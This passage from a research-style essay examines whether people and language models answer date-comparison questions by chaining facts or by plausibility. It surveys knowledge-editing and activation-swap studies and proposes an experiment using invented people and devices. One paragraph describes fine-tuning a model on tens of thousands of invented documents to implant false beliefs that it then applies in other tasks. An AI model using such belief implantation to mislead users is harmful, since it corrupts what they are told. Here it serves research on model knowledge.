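The dates allow a yes to "Could Abraham Lincoln have received a fax?", although the question sounds as absurd as the laptop one. The Scottish inventor Alexander Bain patented an early form of fax machine in 1843, 22 years before Lincoln died in 1865. Lincoln still had almost no chance of receiving a fax, because the first commercial service opened only that year, between Paris and Lyon. To make the test fair, researchers should therefore ask whether the dates allow the event.

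Asked whether a samurai could have faxed Lincoln, a person who believes that the fax dates from the 1960s and chains correctly will say "no". Researchers therefore have to ask each person or model for the relevant dates and check whether the answer follows from them. They should ask people for the dates afterwards, since asking first would prompt them to chain. The main confound is memory, because the samurai claim is popular online and a "yes" may come from having read it. Less famous combinations of facts therefore make better questions.

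Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked whether US presidents could have done things like make a telephone call while in office, and the model had to answer "Possible" or "Not possible" without explaining. It was right more than 90% of the time. However, to avoid disputed answers, they dropped any president whose term fell between a technology's invention and its first recorded use in the White House. That rule excludes Lincoln and the fax, along with most other close cases, so the model could have earned much of its score from a sense of what belongs in which era.

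Their other version, which asked whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time, is harder to answer by judging what sounds plausible. Performance fell as the number of lifetimes grew. GPT-4.1 can order two dates, since it put pairs of twentieth-century events in the right order in all 20 trials, but it ordered lists of five perfectly in only 45%.

In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models. They took 1,600 photographs from 1870–1929 and made a copy of each with a modern object, such as a drone, blended in. They then asked whether the scene was consistent with a stated country and period. When people had noticed the object, they rejected the altered scene 89% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and 91–92% for two Gemini 2.5 models. The human figure comes from only three people, who each judged 40 pairs of pictures per country.

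Because the question states the period, the viewer only has to recall when the object first appeared. Many answers could also depend on how plausible the object looks in that period. On average, 18 models rejected helicopters 60% of the time but traffic cones only 20% of the time, although they nearly always detected both. A helicopter may look more modern than a cone, or the models may be more accurate about its date.

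Supplying the date helps separate these possibilities. When Park and colleagues told GPT-4o when the object appeared, its accuracy on 84 hard pairs rose from 10.7% to 92.9%. It could evidently compare the dates once it had them. But the hint also drew attention to the object, which might alone explain the improvement. When six models had to name their evidence for the same pictures, they mentioned the object in 94% of correct answers and only 9% of wrong ones.

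### Invented people and devices

Suppose a learner reads in one text that Ilven Marr died in the year 412 of an invented calendar, and in another that a craftsman built the first torvane in 437. The learner has never read whether Marr used a torvane, and neither name suggests a period. If the learner reliably answers "no" when asked whether he did, and "yes" to similar questions where that is correct, it must have used information from the texts.

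A learner could often answer correctly from a single date. Suppose the dates are spread evenly over time and researchers pair people with devices at random. A learner who knows only when each person died can say "yes" for those who died in the later half of the period and "no" for the rest, and will be right 75% of the time without comparing any dates. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers overall doesn't remove the problem. Researchers need pairs with fairly close dates, and control questions for which they have taught the learner only one of the dates.

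A learner could also combine the dates while studying. This is easy when each person goes with one device, but 12 people and 12 devices make 144 possible pairs, too many for most people to work out in advance. They could still learn a single timeline, as many people did with the chess rankings.

Researchers have tested both people and models on newly taught facts, but none of those experiments asked both to compare the same invented dates.

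### What an accuracy score can show

Suppose a learner knows when a person died with probability 0.9 and when a device appeared with probability 0.8, and that knowing one doesn't make knowing the other more likely. The learner knows both dates for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the questions. If it chains whenever it can and otherwise guesses between "yes" and "no", its expected accuracy is

0.72 + (0.28 × 0.5) = 0.86.

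A score of 86% would fit this prediction, but it would equally fit a learner who judges plausibility and happens to be right 86% of the time. The two kinds of learner differ in which questions they get right, as the table shows for 100 questions.

| Questions | Correct by chaining | Correct by plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 72 with both dates known | 72 | 62 |
| 28 with at least one date unknown | 14 | 24 |
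| All 100 | 86 | 86 |

Predicting each answer from what the learner knows is therefore a much stronger test than predicting the average. Shi made a similar comparison using the internal states of fine-tuned models answering questions about changed facts. Models trained by three methods answered 36–45% of questions correctly when their internal state for the intermediate item resembled the new item more than the old one in most of the relevant layers. They answered 14–24% of the remaining questions correctly, a difference that an average over all the questions would have hidden.

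People who know one historical date tend to know others, so knowledge of the two dates is rarely independent. This changes the average score only a little. If the learner knows the first date whenever it knows the second, it knows both for 80% of questions and should score 90%. If the overlap is as small as possible, it knows both for 70% and should score 85%.

The bigger problem is that a learner that knows both facts may also be more likely to know the combined answer, which can look like chaining even when results are compared question by question. For example, a learner that never chains might be tested on equal numbers of famous and obscure pairs. For famous pairs, it knows each date 95% of the time and answers the combined question correctly from memory 95% of the time. For obscure pairs, it knows each date half of the time and answers 55% of the combined questions correctly. It then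 scores 86% on questions for which it knows both dates, because most of those pairs are famous, and 60% on the rest, because most of those are obscure. This gap looks like evidence of chaining, but it is due entirely to the difference in fame.

Comparing famous pairs only with other famous pairs would remove the gap in this example. Researchers can also test a fact the question doesn't need, such as where the person was born. If knowing the birthplace predicts success as well as knowing the date of death does, familiarity is the more likely explanation. The best remedy is to teach each learner a randomly chosen set of dates.

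### Changing one fact

If an answer depends on a stored fact, changing the fact should change the answer. *Knowledge editing* changes facts stored in a trained model, usually by altering its weights. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether answers that depend on the edited facts change too. In one example, the edits change the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and move the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville.

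Zhong and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J using ROME, a method that rewrites weights in a single layer. The edited model could reproduce 88% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions that depended on them. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions of those questions. Writing out the steps raised the edited model's score to 19.9%, about half the score before editing.

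Editing often seems to damage a model's knowledge instead of leaving memorised answers in place, so GPT-J's failures don't show that it had stored the combined answers separately. If it had, the edited model should have kept giving the old ones. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with six kinds of follow-up question, on which editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. In a sample of failures after ROME edits, three models gave the original answer only 20–27% of the time. Otherwise they avoided answering or gave another wrong answer. The sample suggests that the edits had damaged what the models knew, though it mixes all six kinds of question.

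Stating the new fact in the prompt worked much better than editing the model. After a ROME edit to a fact about a well-known subject, GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, correctly answered 29% of questions that required one more step of reasoning from the new fact. It answered 92% correctly when the prompt instead began with "Imagine that" and the new fact. The model could use the new fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure after the edit came at least partly from how the edit stored the fact.

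He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared edits made in different layers of GPT-J. When the edited fact was the first hop, accuracy on two-hop questions was 28% with the edit in layer 5 and 3% with it in layer 20. When the edited fact was the second hop, accuracy was 4% with the edit in layer 5 and 10% with it in layer 20. This is what we would expect if the model worked through the hops in order from earlier layers to later ones.

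Writing the same fact into six layers raised average accuracy from 16% to 32%, which He and colleagues attribute partly to the additional routes for chaining. The detailed results suggest that the models used a shortcut instead. Accuracy fell from 28% to 23% when the edited fact came first, and rose from 4% to 40% when it came second, where the correct answer is the word that the edit makes the model produce. The edited models also became prone to giving that word in reply to other questions, and one measure of how well they preserved neighbouring facts fell from 76 to 17 out of 100.

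A cleaner test uses only questions whose answer differs from the word taught. On the part of RippleEdits that meets this condition, Shi's added training signal produced 49–63% correct answers in three models, while an editing method that trains on practice questions written for each change produced 29–31%. According to *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), ordinary edits still often leave a model able to name a new prime minister but not the prime minister's party.

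Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts by training it on 40,000 invented documents about each one, mixed with ordinary web text. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). The model applied this when it wrote code for an oven or estimated what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. A method that edits the model's weights directly did poorly on such tasks.

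The model may have learned some of these conclusions directly instead of working them out in several steps, because the documents had described a whole world in which the false fact was true, including its background and possible consequences. Slocum and colleagues also found that false facts that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

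A changed answer is therefore good evidence of chaining if nothing in the training data stated that answer. An unchanged or nonsensical answer may only mean that the edit went wrong. All of these studies used models. Researchers can correct a date that people have just learned, but they can't make people forget the old one.

### Swapping a date inside a model

Swapping the intermediate result avoids most of the damage that editing causes because it doesn't change the weights. Swaps of Texas for California and spider for ant have changed models' answers as chaining predicts. Shi also ran the swap in reverse. After training models to use a new fact, Shi put the old intermediate item back into their internal state, and accuracy on the new answers fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. When the swap works in both directions, it is harder to explain the results as an accident of disturbing the model.

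A more demanding version of this test would replace the year of Aristotle's death with 1500, 1900, 1970 and 1990 in turn. If the model compares dates, its answer should stay at "no" until the year passes the model's own date for the first laptop, then move towards "could have". If the swap only makes Aristotle seem more modern, the answer should change gradually, and perhaps at the same point for telephones and laptops. The main confound is that the inserted state may carry more than a date, such as associations with the twentieth century. Testing the same state with several devices of different ages would help to reveal this. Researchers have run swaps only on models, and mostly with named things such as places and animals.

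### Response times and interference in people

Response times offer indirect evidence about how people answer. If people retrieve both dates, those who take longer to recall either date should also take longer to answer the combined question. If they judge plausibility, the time should depend mainly on how badly the person and the device fit together. Timed judgements about categories give some support to both accounts. Familiarity is a confound because it speeds up both recalling a date and judging fit.

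Interference separates chaining from pattern matching better, since Reder and Ross found that extra facts about a topic slow recognition of particular sentences but speed up judgements of consistency. A similar experiment with invented people would teach participants several extra facts about half of them, none of which hints at a period. Participants who look up a date should then be slower for the invented people they know more about, while those who judge plausibility should be as fast or faster. The questions must be new, because a remembered answer would also take longer to find.

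If chaining requires people to keep both dates in mind, a second task, such as holding a pattern in memory, should hurt answers that combine the two dates more than answers about one date. But any harder question may suffer in the same way, so researchers would need a one-date question that takes equally long to answer without the second task. We have mainly learned from these methods how people answer questions about categories, stories and altered names. An ordinary transformer runs the same layers for every question, so its speed can't be interpreted the way a person's can.

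### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also look for the training documents that led a model to an answer. *Influence functions* estimate how much the answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied them to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and searched a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for influential documents.

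For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were largely different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of one type, which suggests the models had learned a method from them.

If the model answers the laptop question by chaining, texts about Aristotle's life, texts about early laptops and texts that compare other dates should all be influential. If it remembers the answer, documents that contain the question itself should matter most. But even without chaining, a text about Aristotle's life could raise the probability of "no" by strengthening his association with antiquity. The method is also approximate, and a sample of documents may miss the one that states the answer.

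Yang and colleagues used a simpler search, which looks for documents that mention both the starting item and the answer. It wouldn't work for yes/no questions, because the word "no" appears in so many documents. A search would have to look for documents that mention both the person and the device instead. Neither method can work on people, because nobody has recorded what they have read.

### One design for people and models

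This design combines several of these tests and suits both people and models. It uses an invented country with an 800-year calendar, plus 12 invented people and 12 invented devices, each described in its own short text. Eight of the people's texts give a year of death, and eight of the devices' texts give a year of invention. The other eight texts give no date, though the researchers have secretly assigned one to each of those people and devices. The researchers match dates to names at random and choose anew for each learner which dates to leave out, so no name is easier than another on average.

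Human learners study the texts over two days until they can give at least 90% of the stated dates. Models learn the same texts through fine-tuning, with each text worded in about 30 ways, as in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Both groups also practise the rule on invented people and devices that never appear in the test, since models trained from scratch needed such practice to compare dates.

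The test has 48 questions of the form "Could Ilven Marr have used a torvane?", and the correct answer is yes for half of them. For 24 questions, the learner has studied both dates, which are never more than 150 years apart. For the other 24, the control questions, it has studied only the person's date (12 questions) or only the device's (12 questions). The controls measure how well a learner can answer from one date alone.

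Halfway through, learners receive corrections to some of the dates. The corrections reverse the right answer to half of the remaining two-date questions. An equal number of sham corrections change only a detail such as a birthplace. No question appears twice, so learners can't repeat an earlier answer. The table shows the results expected from different ways of answering.

| How the learner answers | Both dates studied | One date studied | After a correction reverses the answer |
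|---|---|---|---|
| Chains both dates when asked | Nearly all correct | Little better than guessing | New answer |
| Uses only one date | Little better than guessing | Little better than guessing | New answer only if that date changed |
| Combined the pair while studying | Nearly all correct | Little better than guessing | Old answer, at least at first |
| Goes by association or plausibility | Guessing | Guessing | No consistent change |

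Learners first answer without writing any steps, then answer again with written steps. People give their first answers under time pressure. The researchers then ask for each date separately and predict every answer from the dates the learner gives. They also teach people extra facts about half of the characters to test for interference. In models whose internal states they can access, they swap dates.

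A model that fails should take two more tests before anyone concludes that it can't chain. Answering with the texts in its prompt shows whether it can apply the rule. Comparing real dates, both before and after fine-tuning, shows whether the training damaged an ability it already had. People and models both finish with 24 real near misses, such as Caesar and tomatoes, which test whether those who chain invented dates also chain facts learned in ordinary life.

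With about 120 people, the main comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy between two-date and one-date questions. This assumes that the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a standard error of 20/√120, or 1.8 points. For models, each training run with a new set of dates would count as one participant. Forty runs for each of three models, including a looped one, would also total 120.
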